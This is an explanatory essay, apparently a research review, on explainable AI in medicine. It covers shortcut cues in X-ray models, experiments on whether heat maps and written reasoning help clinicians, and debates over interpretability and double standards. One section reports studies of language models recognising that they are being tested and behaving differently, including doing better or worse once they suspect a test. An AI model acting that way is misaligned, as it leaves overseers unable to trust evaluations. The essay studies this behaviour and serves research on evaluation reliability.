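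The edits are the most convincing evidence because they show directly how changing the suspected cue affects the answer, whereas a heat map can be misleading. But the researchers used the heat maps to decide which edits to try.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not use medical AI without explainable AI. Their results support inspecting models, but not quite in the way Hinton objected to. In both studies, external testing revealed a problem and inspection then identified the cues behind it. A small team did this work before anyone relied on the models for patient care. A hospital could require such an audit of every model without also needing an explanation for each output.

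Their stronger argument for inspection is that external tests can miss a cue that exists everywhere. Patients with Covid-19 were positioned differently from the other patients in both of their datasets, so even the scores of 0.70 to 0.76 may partly reflect posture. Zech and colleagues make the same point about collapsed lungs. A network that relies on seeing a chest drain will do well in any hospital that treats the condition with drains, but it will miss patients who have just arrived and don't have one yet. Testers could catch this by scoring patients without drains separately, but only if someone already suspects that the network relies on drains.

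Researchers can also inspect the data before they train a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that each look for one irrelevant property, such as how sharp an image is. If such a model can separate the positive X-rays from the negative ones, the collection contains a shortcut. The paper reports shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular public collection, but none in three collections that medical professionals had assembled. This check is a low-effort precaution, but it covers only the properties that somebody has built a model to look for.

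### Systems that recognise a test

A pneumonia detector that uses the wrong cue does so both in tests and on a ward, but a language model can sometimes detect from a conversation that it is being tested, and may then behave differently than it would in ordinary use.

Suppose you are 90% sure that a system is safe, meaning that it would pass every test, and that an unsafe system would fail 5% of tests. If the system passes 100 tests, you should be almost certain:

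P(safe, given 100 passes) = 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.95¹⁰⁰) = 99.9%

Now suppose that an unsafe system would recognise every test and behave well in it. It would also pass all 100, so the 0.95 in the formula becomes 1 and you are still only 90% sure. Most real systems would presumably fall somewhere in between:

| Share of tests that an unsafe system recognises | Confidence after 100 passes | After 1,000 passes |
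|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.1% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 93.7% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 93.7% |
| All | 90% | 90% |

If an unsafe system recognises 90% of tests and behaves well whenever it does, testers need about ten times as many tests to reach the same confidence as if it recognised none, assuming it misses tests at random. If it misses only harmless tests and recognises the ones about blackmail, passing any number of tests gives no reassurance about blackmail.

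*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 language models can distinguish 413 records of tests from 333 records of people using AI systems for their own purposes. Each model answered up to five questions about each record, such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. The area under the curve ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested from each company did best, and all three have since released newer ones.

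These models missed many tests, but they recognised tests well enough to make a clean record less reassuring. The measurements are also sensitive to details such as which model wrote a conversation. That accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores, and all the models tended to take conversations written by Claude models for real use. Li and colleagues corrected for this effect.

They also note that a model able to recognise a test may not do so unasked or act on it, and they did not measure whether models do either. There is some evidence that models do both. Li and colleagues cite Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, which found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about whether it was in a test in up to a third of runs of some experiments. Anthropic reported that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned such suspicions rose from 20% to 80% during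 training. These figures probably understate how often models recognise tests, since a model can do so without writing that it has. In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that recognising a test made models less likely to act deceptively in it. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, Claude behaved worse after researchers suppressed patterns such as "fake" and "fictional", which fits that finding, though the doubts that Nanda raised still apply.

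Recognizing a test can also make a model's results worse. The model might behave badly because it has worked out that nobody in the simulation can get hurt, or do worse than it could on a test of dangerous abilities. So a failed test doesn't always prove what the model would do in real use either.

Replacing the tests that models recognise most easily with tests built from real conversations is a better remedy than adding more tests of the same kind. *EvalDetectBench* also measures which tests those are. Developers can monitor what their systems do in ordinary use, but monitoring finds a harm only once the system has at least attempted it. For harms too serious to allow even once, that leaves inspecting the inside of the model. Researchers have found internal signs that several models recognise tests, and have changed the models' behaviour by altering those signs. They can't yet show that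 a model without such signs would behave the same way when nobody is testing it.

None of this evidence comes from networks that read a scan and give a probability. A hospital choosing a cancer detector has more reason to worry that its patients differ from those the detector was trained on, or that the detector relies on the wrong cues, and it can check for both by testing the detector on its own old scans.

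## Do explanations help people judge when to rely on an AI system?

A hospital can test a cancer detector on old scans to learn how often it is wrong, but a doctor still has to judge which of today's results are wrong. Supporters of explanations hope to make that easier. For example, if a heat map shows that the detector was responding to the patient's collarbone, the doctor has a reason to doubt its warning about the lung. Researchers usually test whether explanations help by giving all participants advice from the same AI system and showing explanations to only some of them.

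### Trusting more and trusting when right

People who see explanations might make better decisions because they can tell good advice from bad. Or they might just follow more of the advice, which improves their accuracy if the system is usually right.

Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions and is right in a share p of cases. People accept its right answers at a rate a and its wrong answers at a rate b. Anyone who rejects a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question ends up with the right one, so:

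accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

If the system is right 90% of the time, two different explanations might have these effects:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80% | 50% | 77% |
| Explanation that makes people more trusting | 90% | 60% | 85% |
| Explanation that helps people catch errors | 80% | 20% | 80% |

The first explanation produces higher accuracy, although people who see it accept more of the system's errors. The ranking would reverse if the system were right only half the time. The extra trust would then leave accuracy at 65%, while catching more errors would raise it to 80%. To find out whether explanations improve people's judgement, researchers therefore have to report results for right and wrong advice separately.

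Some studies can't show whether explanations help people judge when to rely on an AI system, because the system never gave wrong advice. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, all the advice was correct, so participants could only gain by trusting it more. Other researchers ask people how much they trust a system. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* reviews seven such studies of medical imaging. Four linked explanations to higher trust, two found little or no effect and one was unclear. But people can report more trust for bad reasons. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* cites an experiment in which explanations that gave no insight into the advice produced about as much reported trust as real ones.

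Doctors also seem to prefer explanations that resemble their own thinking. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians trusted a system slightly more when its reasons overlapped with theirs (the correlation was 0.087). *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports interviews about a system that judges a cancer's stage, or how far it has spread. Trust was highest with the explanations closest to clinical reasoning. A more basic kind of explanation let doctors check individual lesions for mistakes, but not how the system got from the lesions to the stage.

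In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues paired people with AI systems about as accurate as they were, so that nobody could gain much by just deferring to the AI. People and AI together did better than either alone, but explanations didn't increase the gain. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether or not it was correct.

### Heat maps and boxes on X-rays

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from their symptoms, test results and chest X-rays. An AI model estimated the likelihood of three possible causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Participants diagnosed two patients without AI, three with a reasonably accurate model and three with one the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of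 the participants also saw heat maps intended to explain the model's estimates.

One of the biased models rated pneumonia as likely if the patient was 80 or older. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the model's heat maps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, which are unrelated to pneumonia. Anyone who understood the maps could have seen that something was wrong with the model.

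Without AI, participants were right 73% of the time. The table shows how the models changed that, in percentage points.

| | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, accuracy was about 2 points higher when heat maps were shown, but the plausible range ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 better, so the heat maps may have helped a little. Even a 7.2-point gain would have made up less than two thirds of the accuracy lost to the biased models.

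These heat maps highlighted the cue the model was using, so the main problem was not that they misrepresented the model, as many heat maps do. Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A doctor who sees colour over the patient's bones might well think the heat map is a bit blurry and still believe the diagnosis.

Boxes drawn on an X-ray to explain an AI system's advice can make doctors more trusting. *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes an experiment by Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues. They had 220 doctors, 132 of them radiologists, read eight chest X-rays with advice that supposedly came from an AI system. The advice was correct for six X-rays and wrong for two. Some doctors saw local explanations, which were boxes around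 the suspicious areas, while others saw global explanations, which compared the X-ray with a typical example of the suggested disease.

| Doctors' accuracy | Local explanations | Global explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Because six of every eight suggestions were correct, these figures give an overall accuracy of about 75% with boxes and 70% with comparison images. Taken at face value, they imply that boxes would lead to higher accuracy for any system that was right more than a quarter of the time. But the doctors who saw boxes were no better at spotting wrong advice. The small difference in the bottom row could easily be chance, and the researchers warn that they may have had too few cases to detect a real difference.

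The researchers also measured how quickly doctors came to agree with the advice, which they call "simple trust". Doctors agreed faster when the advice came with boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong. They didn't rate the boxes as more useful or feel more confident in their diagnoses, so they were probably unaware of the effect.

The experiment had no group without explanations, so we can't tell whether either kind was better than none. We also don't know how many of the cases with wrong advice these doctors would have got right on their own. Three radiologists prepared the explanations by hand to imitate a very good AI system, and explanations from actual systems would often be worse.

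The best results for heat maps come from Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. They had Siemens factory workers check 200 images of circuit boards for defects, and radiologists check 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Everyone saw the AI system's score from 0 to 100 for each image, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heat map. The maps improved performance by 7.7 percentage points among the factory workers and 4.7 among the radiologists. Trust was also better calibrated among people with heat maps, who were more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

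The evidence about overruling is more limited than it looks. Judging from the accuracy figures that Senoner and colleagues report, each system seems to have made only five mistakes. This means that participants' ability to catch errors was tested on only ten images in all, no matter how many people took part. A heat map might work much less well on other kinds of mistake.

These tasks also suited heat maps. Explanations probably help most when they make an answer easy to check. If a map highlights a spot on a circuit board, the worker can look there for a missing part without knowing how the system works. Jabbour's participants had to weigh an X-ray against a patient's history and blood tests, so looking harder at the highlighted area couldn't settle the diagnosis.

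Senoner and colleagues didn't tell participants how accurate the systems were, so the experiments don't show how much a heat map adds for someone who knows a system's track record. A factory worker who knew the system had been wrong on only five of 200 boards might have followed it more closely even without a heat map.

Other doctors have gained less from explanations. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with heat maps as well. The gain from the heat maps could have been due to chance. The reviewers rated only eight of the studies they assessed, or 16%, as having a low risk of bias, so there is little good evidence either way.

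### Good explanations of wrong answers

An AI system can diagnose pneumonia correctly but describe the lungs wrongly, or the reverse. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) studied how such mismatches affected 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists.

Each participant judged 80 X-rays with suggestions from a system that was right 70% of the time. They saw the suggestion alone for 20 X-rays, with a heat map for 20, with a written explanation for 20, and with both for 20. The researchers told them that the four formats came from different AI models, although all four used the same classifier.

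Overall, participants did about equally well in all four conditions. But when the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy with written explanations was 6.2 percentage points lower than with heat maps and 7.3 points lower than with both together. They still liked the written explanations best, and thought the model with heat maps was on average 17% less accurate than the one that wrote explanations.

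Three radiologists had rated the medical content of each explanation. This let Kayser and colleagues sort the explanations into four kinds:

| | Better explanation | Worse explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestion | Convincing | Confusing |
| Wrong suggestion | Misleading | Revealing |

Explanations helped when their quality matched that of the suggestion. In the convincing and revealing cases, people who saw a heat map and a written explanation together were 6.3 points more accurate than people who saw no explanation. In the confusing and misleading cases, heat maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. Written explanations alone did not help even in the favourable cases. In the misleading cases, they made people about 10% more likely to agree with a wrong suggestion than people who saw no explanation.

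A doctor can't look up which of the four kinds she is dealing with, because she doesn't know whether the suggestion is right. She can use the quality of the explanation as a clue, provided that bad explanations mostly accompany wrong answers. Suppose she notices a flaw in 60% of the explanations for wrong answers and 20% of those for right ones. With a system that is right 70% of the time, the chance that its answer is right becomes:

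- Flaw noticed: (0.7 × 0.2) ÷ (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 44%
- No flaw noticed: (0.7 × 0.8) ÷ (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 82%

If a doctor notices flaws equally often in the explanations of right and wrong answers, the chance that an answer is right stays at 70%, however convincing its explanation is. Developers could therefore make explanations less useful by training a system to write them better. If the training removes the flaws but not the wrong answers, doctors lose a clue to which answers are wrong.

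The calculation applies even if the explanation is unfaithful, because an invented account of an answer could still be a useful clue if it tends to go wrong when the answer does. Faithfulness matters much more to an engineer who wants to know whether the system is relying on a metal token in the corner of the X-ray.

### Step-by-step reasoning

Language models can write much longer explanations than those Kayser and colleagues used. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases from a medical journal's image quiz and asked them to type in a diagnosis. One group worked without AI. The others got advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis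 with step-by-step reasoning.

Radiologists who saw the reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw the plain diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors, but this doesn't match the rates at which the radiologists followed its advice. The ranges in the table cover advice with correct and with incorrect explanations, and the last column counts only the first diagnosis on the list.

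| | Plain diagnosis | Step-by-step reasoning | List of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 80% | 65% |
| Radiologists followed right advice | 81–90% | 91–94% | 75–88% |
| Radiologists followed wrong advice | 25–31% | 30% | 63–80% |

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning were more likely to follow right advice than those who saw only its diagnosis, but no less likely to follow wrong advice. They also got better advice, because GPT-4 solved one more of the 20 cases when it wrote out its reasoning. That one case could raise their accuracy by up to 5 percentage points.

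Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate these effects. When they looked only at cases in which GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations were equally good or bad in every format, radiologists were right 94% of the time with the reasoning and 90% with the plain diagnosis, a difference that was not significant. That comparison left out the cases where the format might have mattered most. In another analysis, which kept all the cases and adjusted for GPT-4's errors, radiologists still did better with the reasoning. Showing the reasoning may therefore have helped, but probably by less than 7 percentage points, and the experiment provides little evidence that it helped people catch errors.

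The list of five had a much clearer effect, which was harmful. Doctors use such lists themselves to avoid settling on a diagnosis too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that radiologists see a list of five as complete and stop considering anything that isn't on it. People designing explanations could easily have expected the list to help, which is a good reason to test each format before doctors use it.

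### Aspirin, lithium and the "lethal prejudice"

If explanations often fail to help doctors catch errors, giving up any accuracy to get them may seem foolish. The philosopher Alex John London argued along these lines in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it works, and have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century although nobody is sure why it works. London thinks patients care more about whether a treatment works than about whether their doctor knows why. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) quotes his conclusion that, without evidence of other benefits to patients, a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice".

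The argument for putting accuracy above interpretability is strong if the more accurate system saves more people. Suppose an interpretable detector misses ten more cancers in every 100,000 women than a black box does. Anyone who insists on the interpretable detector should be able to say how those ten women benefit from it. Members of the public seem to agree. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which members of citizens' juries were less inclined to put interpretability above accuracy in healthcare than in other fields.

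But the comparison with drugs depends on a kind of evidence that many AI systems lack. Doctors know that lithium works because patients who take it get better. A detector's accuracy only measures how often its answers are right, and right answers don't always help patients. In the English trial of chest X-rays, for instance, faster reports did not lead to faster diagnoses of lung cancer. London's comparison is a much stronger argument for trusting a black box that has improved patients' health in a trial than for trusting one that has only scored well on old scans.

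Hatherley and colleagues make a similar point in their reply to London. They argue that the benefit to patients depends on what doctors do with a system's outputs, so a less accurate system that doctors use well could be better than a more accurate one that they use badly. The formula from earlier shows how. Suppose a black box is right 92% of the time and an interpretable model 90%, and doctors accept 90% of the right answers from either:

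| | Wrong answers accepted | Doctors' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | 70% | 85.2% |
| Interpretable model, if doctors catch more of its errors | 40% | 87.0% |
| Interpretable model, if they don't | 70% | 84.0% |

Whether Hatherley and colleagues are right about a particular system therefore depends on how many more errors doctors catch when they can follow its reasoning. The experiments only weakly support their view. Senoner and colleagues found that explanations helped people catch errors, while Jabbour, Prinster and Spitzer's teams found no clear improvement. All of these teams added explanations to a black box or an imitation of one. Hatherley and colleagues are sceptical of such post hoc explanations and defend interpretable models, which none of the teams tested.

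They also argue that doctors may refuse to use a system they don't understand. They cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well, which is more common when people find the algorithm opaque. If doctors won't use the more accurate system, its accuracy doesn't help patients, so designers have a reason to build an interpretable one even if the doctors are merely prejudiced. This is a sensible argument about what to build, but it doesn't show that the doctors are right to refuse. Hospitals, at least, are often willing to buy black boxes, as many did with Epic's first sepsis model.

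London and his critics disagree less than their language suggests, because both want evidence that patients benefit. London objects to preferring simpler models without that evidence, while Hatherley and colleagues object to preferring accurate ones without it and call that a lethal prejudice too. A trial could randomly assign doctors to an interpretable model or a more accurate black box and then follow their patients, which could show which side is right about those two systems.

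### Do interpretable models have to be less accurate?

In some fields, people may not have to choose between a system with a good track record and one whose reasoning they can follow. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is largely a myth. She thinks simple models can usually match the accuracy of neural networks when the data are a table of meaningful facts, such as age, blood pressure and previous illnesses. Simple models may even be more accurate in the end, because researchers who can see how a model works can find mistakes in their data and improve the model. Rudin would allow black boxes in high-stakes decisions only after someone has shown that no interpretable model is as accurate.

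Her claim is more controversial for images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. She and Joanna Radin point to several image networks that researchers made more interpretable with little loss of accuracy. The US defence research agency DARPA took the opposite view when it announced its explainable AI project in 2016, writing that the best-performing methods are often the least explainable. Each view could be right in different fields, and developers can find out by building both kinds of model and comparing them. The experiments on doctors can't settle this question, because they measure how people use explanations, not how accurate interpretable models are.

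Rudin also argues that post hoc explanations must be wrong, because an explanation that matched a black box completely would be the same as the black box, and nobody would need the original. This shows that a useful explanation has to leave something out, but what it includes can still be true. For example, "The model relied on bone density" could be true and useful even though it omits thousands of smaller influences.

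People can misread interpretable models too. In 2020 Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed another 197 about two tools, one that produced post hoc explanations and one that built an interpretable model by drawing a separate curve for each factor and adding up the results. Many of the data scientists trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. If even data scientists have this trouble, doctors may need training before an interpretable model is of much use to them.

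### What critics of post hoc explanations recommend instead

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam share Rudin's doubts about post hoc explanations but draw a different conclusion. They argue that current methods are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients. Even an accurate account of how a model reached its output would not show that the doctor should accept it. They recommend testing systems rigorously, both where developers built them and elsewhere, and warn against requiring explanations. Their position is close to Hinton's in practice, but they don't base it on the claim that people can't explain themselves.

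The experiments are more directly relevant to this claim than to any of the others. Jabbour's participants had the kind of explanation that Ghassemi and colleagues criticise, and it did little to protect them from a biased model. But the results from the factory and the lung X-rays suggest that such explanations sometimes help.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* uses Senoner's results to argue that explanations can help doctors without reproducing a system's exact reasoning. It also cites an experiment in which explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change if the input changed. A doctor who can make such predictions knows something useful about the system even if she can't follow its calculations. But the paper also cites work in which explanations made people more likely to follow the machine blindly, and one experiment in which people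 did worse with explanations than without them.

The paper suggests that developers could reduce this risk by making a doctor enter her own diagnosis before she sees the system's, making her wait 30 seconds, or showing her several explanations instead of one. Each of these slows her down, and a radiologist who reads a hundred scans a day may object. In the experiment by Kayser and colleagues, people already took 43 seconds per X-ray with both kinds of explanation, compared with 36 seconds without any.

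One good experiment is enough to show that post hoc explanations can help, but a hospital needs to know whether they will help its own doctors with the system it has bought. It could find out fairly cheaply by showing its doctors old scans with known diagnoses, including some the system actually got wrong, and counting how often they follow right and wrong advice with and without explanations.

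## Is the demand for explanations a bias?

A hospital can test whether explanations help its doctors. But many people believe an AI system should explain its decisions even if the explanations don't improve anyone's accuracy, and they seldom ask as much of a judge or a radiologist. If no difference between machines and people justifies this different standard, Hinton is right and the demand is a prejudice.

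### The charge of a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) made the charge in detail in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. One of their targets was a committee of Britain's House of Lords, which had said that nobody should deploy an AI system that could substantially affect a person's life unless the system could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee also wanted regulators to be able to insist on more transparent systems in fields such as medicine and finance, even if those systems were somewhat less accurate. Zerilli and colleagues replied that the people who now make these decisions don't meet that standard. A judge gives reasons for a sentence, but she couldn't describe the mental processes that produced it, and nobody asks her to.

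Zerilli and colleagues think AI systems should give the kind of explanation that people give each other. Suppose Mary stays at home on Saturday night. A neuroscientist with perfect instruments could explain this by listing the states of billions of brain cells. Her friends would rather hear that she overspent last week and is saving for a house. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this second approach, explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires, the intentional stance. Such explanations are short, pick out a few important factors, and show why Mary stayed in instead of going out. Zerilli and colleagues argue that someone refused a loan needs a similar explanation from the lender, and that a description of the network's weights would not help him.

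So they support a right to explanation. They disagree with the committee about what form it should take, whereas Hinton objected to requiring explanations at all. But an explanation like Mary's is useful only if it is roughly true. Mary probably knows that money was on her mind. For a neural network, somebody has to work out the few decisive factors with a post hoc method, and many of those methods do badly in tests.

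In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill reduces the double standard charge to two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if they are, it is a mistake to worry that AI systems should be more transparent. The second premise is easy to doubt, because humans and AI systems could both be too opaque, just as an inspector can complain about two restaurants with equally dirty kitchens.

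Mazurowski (2021), in *Do We Expect More from Radiology AI than from Radiologists?*, more or less agrees with the inspector. He accepts that people expect different things of AI and radiologists, but he considers the mistrust of AI justified because it is hard to know how a poorly understood algorithm will behave in a new situation. He criticises the comfort people take in assuming that a radiologist thinks as they do. He wants similar expectations of both, with a healthy mistrust of each. A hospital could therefore remove the double standard by asking more of its radiologists, for instance by counting how many cancers each one misses.

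### How well people think they understand a judge or a doctor

Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, tested whether that comfort is based on an illusion. They used a method from earlier research, which had found that people think they know how everyday devices work until someone asks them to explain one.

In three experiments, each with about 400 people recruited online, half the participants read about a judge estimating whether a prisoner would reoffend, a recruiter assessing video interviews, or a radiologist reading MRI scans. The other half read about an algorithm doing the same job. Some participants immediately rated how well they understood the way the decision-maker worked, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Others first had to write out the process in detail.

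| Average rating of own understanding | Person, rated straight away | Algorithm, rated straight away | Person, after trying to explain | Algorithm, after trying to explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| Job interviews | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| MRI scans | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

People felt they understood the radiologist much better than the algorithm, by 1.52 points. Among those who had tried to explain the process, the gap was only 0.33. The gap shrank less for recruiters, perhaps because many participants had been to a job interview and actually knew something about how recruiters decide.

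Bonezzi and colleagues think people imagine how they would do a job themselves and assume that another person does it in much the same way. To test this, they told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to judge the risk of reoffending, and told others that people find it very difficult. Participants rated how well they understood the process used by a judge or an algorithm, before and after trying to explain it. Ratings for a judge fell by 1.38 points among those told the task was easy and by 0.48 among those told it was very difficult. For an algorithm, the difference between the two groups was small enough to be chance.

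In another experiment, some participants first wrote about what made them different from a radiologist. This cut the fall in their ratings of how well they understood the radiologist from 1.06 points to 0.36, mostly because they claimed less understanding initially. Few of them presumably had experience diagnosing arthritis from an MRI scan, so they had no good reason to think a radiologist's mind worked like theirs.

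*Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) found a similar illusion in five experiments with 2,699 people. In one, participants rated how well they understood the way a doctor or an algorithm checks skin scans for cancer. After they tried to explain it, the average rating fell from 5.1 to 4.5 for the doctor, but only from 4.0 to 3.8 for the algorithm. The illusion also made people less willing to use an algorithm, because they compared it with a doctor they wrongly thought they understood.

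The researchers then ran Google advertisements for an app that checks moles. One version said that the app's algorithm checks whether moles are cancerous, and 3.3% of the people who saw it clicked. The other said that the algorithm checks how similar a mole's shape, size and colour are to those of cancerous moles, and 6.4% clicked. The extra detail doesn't show how often the app is right, and an advertisement for a useless app could include it too. Some of the demand for explanations is probably a wish for this sort of reassurance, and an explanation that provides it may not help the user.

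These experiments are good evidence that people overrate their understanding of other people, but much weaker evidence that judges and radiologists are black boxes, because the participants were members of the public describing someone else's job. A radiologist could have explained better how radiologists read scans. The researchers also asked about the process in general, but a patient can use a specific finding, such as worn cartilage in her left knee, without knowing how anyone reads an MRI scan.

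The results also don't imply that asking machines for reasons is a mistake. Someone who discovers she doesn't understand how judges assess prisoners could reasonably start asking judges for more explanation. Bonezzi and colleagues suggest instead that it may be impractical, and perhaps harmful, to demand more transparency from algorithms than from people who are less accurate.

That advice is right only if the more accurate algorithm leads to better decisions, and it may not when a person has the final say. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) describes an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters evaluated 44 job candidates with the help of an AI system. Recruiters whose system was right 85% of the time did worse than those whose system was right 75% of the time, apparently because they put in less effort.

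### Four differences between machines and people

Even people who view judges realistically might hold machines to a higher standard. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) argue that they should, because people design machines. Their example is the 2018 crash of Lion Air Flight 610, which killed all 189 people on board. The plane, a Boeing 737 Max, had software that adjusted its angle in flight and relied heavily on one sensor. When the sensor failed, the software pushed the nose down.

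If we explain the software as we explained Mary's evening, we say that it "believed" the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct this. That doesn't help an engineer prevent the next crash. She needs to know that the design allowed one faulty sensor to have such an effect. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that we can redesign software much more easily than we can rewire a brain, so we are more responsible for what software does. They conclude that algorithms should face a higher standard by default, but accept that the standard could be relaxed if it kept a valuable system out of use.

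The argument is persuasive about the plane, but it supports a duty to examine designs more than a right to have each output explained. A passenger gains nothing from an explanation every time the tail moves. Accident investigators also examine human failures, asking how long a pilot had slept and how the airline had trained him. Boeing's engineers could read the software's rules, but they would learn very little from reading a neural network's weights. The maker of a cancer detector can meet its responsibility by checking whether the network relies on the wrong cues and testing it on damaged images.

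Another difference, according to Scientific American's *How Can We Trust AI If We Don't Know How It Works*, is that people can largely predict one another because they share the same human experience, which AI systems lack. Buijsman mentions a Tesla whose software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed down on the motorway. A passenger can be confident that a human driver won't do this, even if she knows nothing of his record. An examiner can also pass a learner after a short test, because someone who stops for a pedestrian in a red coat will surely stop for one in a blue coat, but somebody has to check whether a neural network would do the same.

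This is a good reason to want a longer and more varied track record from a machine than from a person, but a weaker reason to want explanations, because engineers could discover the problem with the moon by testing the car on more nights. Shared experience also helps only with errors people can imagine making, and hardly any of the stocking shoppers could imagine choosing by position. The essay adds that a driver who has to choose between hitting a child and crashing can at least explain the choice afterwards. But he would have made it in a fraction of a second, and people are least reliable at explaining decisions made that quickly.

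People are also easier to correct. *Should It Be Easier to Trust Machines or Harder to Trust Humans?*, a blog post by the software company Galois based on a 2021 talk, doubts that explanations are what set people apart from machines, since we let people drive without asking them to explain every decision in their driving test. It suggests that we trust people because we can teach them in words. An instructor can tell a careless learner that a pedestrian on a crossing makes the situation dangerous. Both know what a pedestrian is, so the learner can apply the lesson to any pedestrian in any weather. An image classifier may not have a concept reliable enough to apply such a lesson. The post cites researchers who painted a model turtle so that Google's classifier almost always classified it as a rifle.

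Telling people they are wrong doesn't always work either. Zerilli and colleagues point out that contrary evidence may not shift a lifetime of racial prejudice, whereas developers can often improve a face-recognition system that fails on Asian faces by training it on more of them. They admit that this won't help if the data reflect the prejudices of the police. Buijsman notes that changing the inside of a network can also have unintended effects, so developers have less control than this suggests. Language models have narrowed the gap since 2021, because a user can often correct one in plain words, at least for the rest of the conversation. But users still can't correct a network this way if it outputs only a probability of cancer.

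A driving instructor mainly needs to see a learner's mistakes to correct them, but the learner's explanation also helps. If she says of a pedestrian, "I thought he was waiting for the bus", the instructor knows what to teach her. Developers likewise have a reason to want faithful explanations of an AI system's errors, even if its users don't need them.

Scale may be the most important of the four differences. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of creditworthy applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five refuse the same creditworthy person is:

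0.1⁵ = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

If all five lenders buy the same model and give it the same data, they make the same mistakes, and the chance that all five wrongly reject an applicant is 1 in 10. Each lender is equally accurate whether or not they share a model, so nobody could learn from any one lender's track record that thousands of people can no longer borrow anywhere.

Human lenders don't make independent mistakes either, because they often share a prejudice or a training manual. An error that repeats everywhere is also easier to notice, and developers can correct it with one update. Regulators could reduce the danger by encouraging lenders to use different models, without requiring explanations. But scale makes each explanation more valuable. If one applicant learns that the model has counted a loan she has already repaid, she may have found a fault that affects thousands of others.

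### Reasons that cause and reasons that justify

All four differences are about preventing errors, and better testing could prevent many of those. People who ask for reasons often want something else. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) illustrates this with John, who worries that he has caught a blood-borne disease. He gives blood because the donation service will test it and tell him the result. This is his motivating reason, the one that moved him to act. But it doesn't justify giving blood, because he puts other people at risk and his doctor could have tested him. A justifying reason, also called a normative reason, is one that actually counts in favour of an action.

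Unless it has evidence of something like a bribe, an American appeals court usually checks only whether the reasons a trial judge gave are sound in law. It doesn't try to find out what moved her, even if its judges suspect that she favours the police because she used to be a prosecutor. She may have decided by instinct and written the reasons afterwards, but the court can still check them because they are claims about the case and the law. To check a claim about what moved her, it would have to know what went on in her mind.

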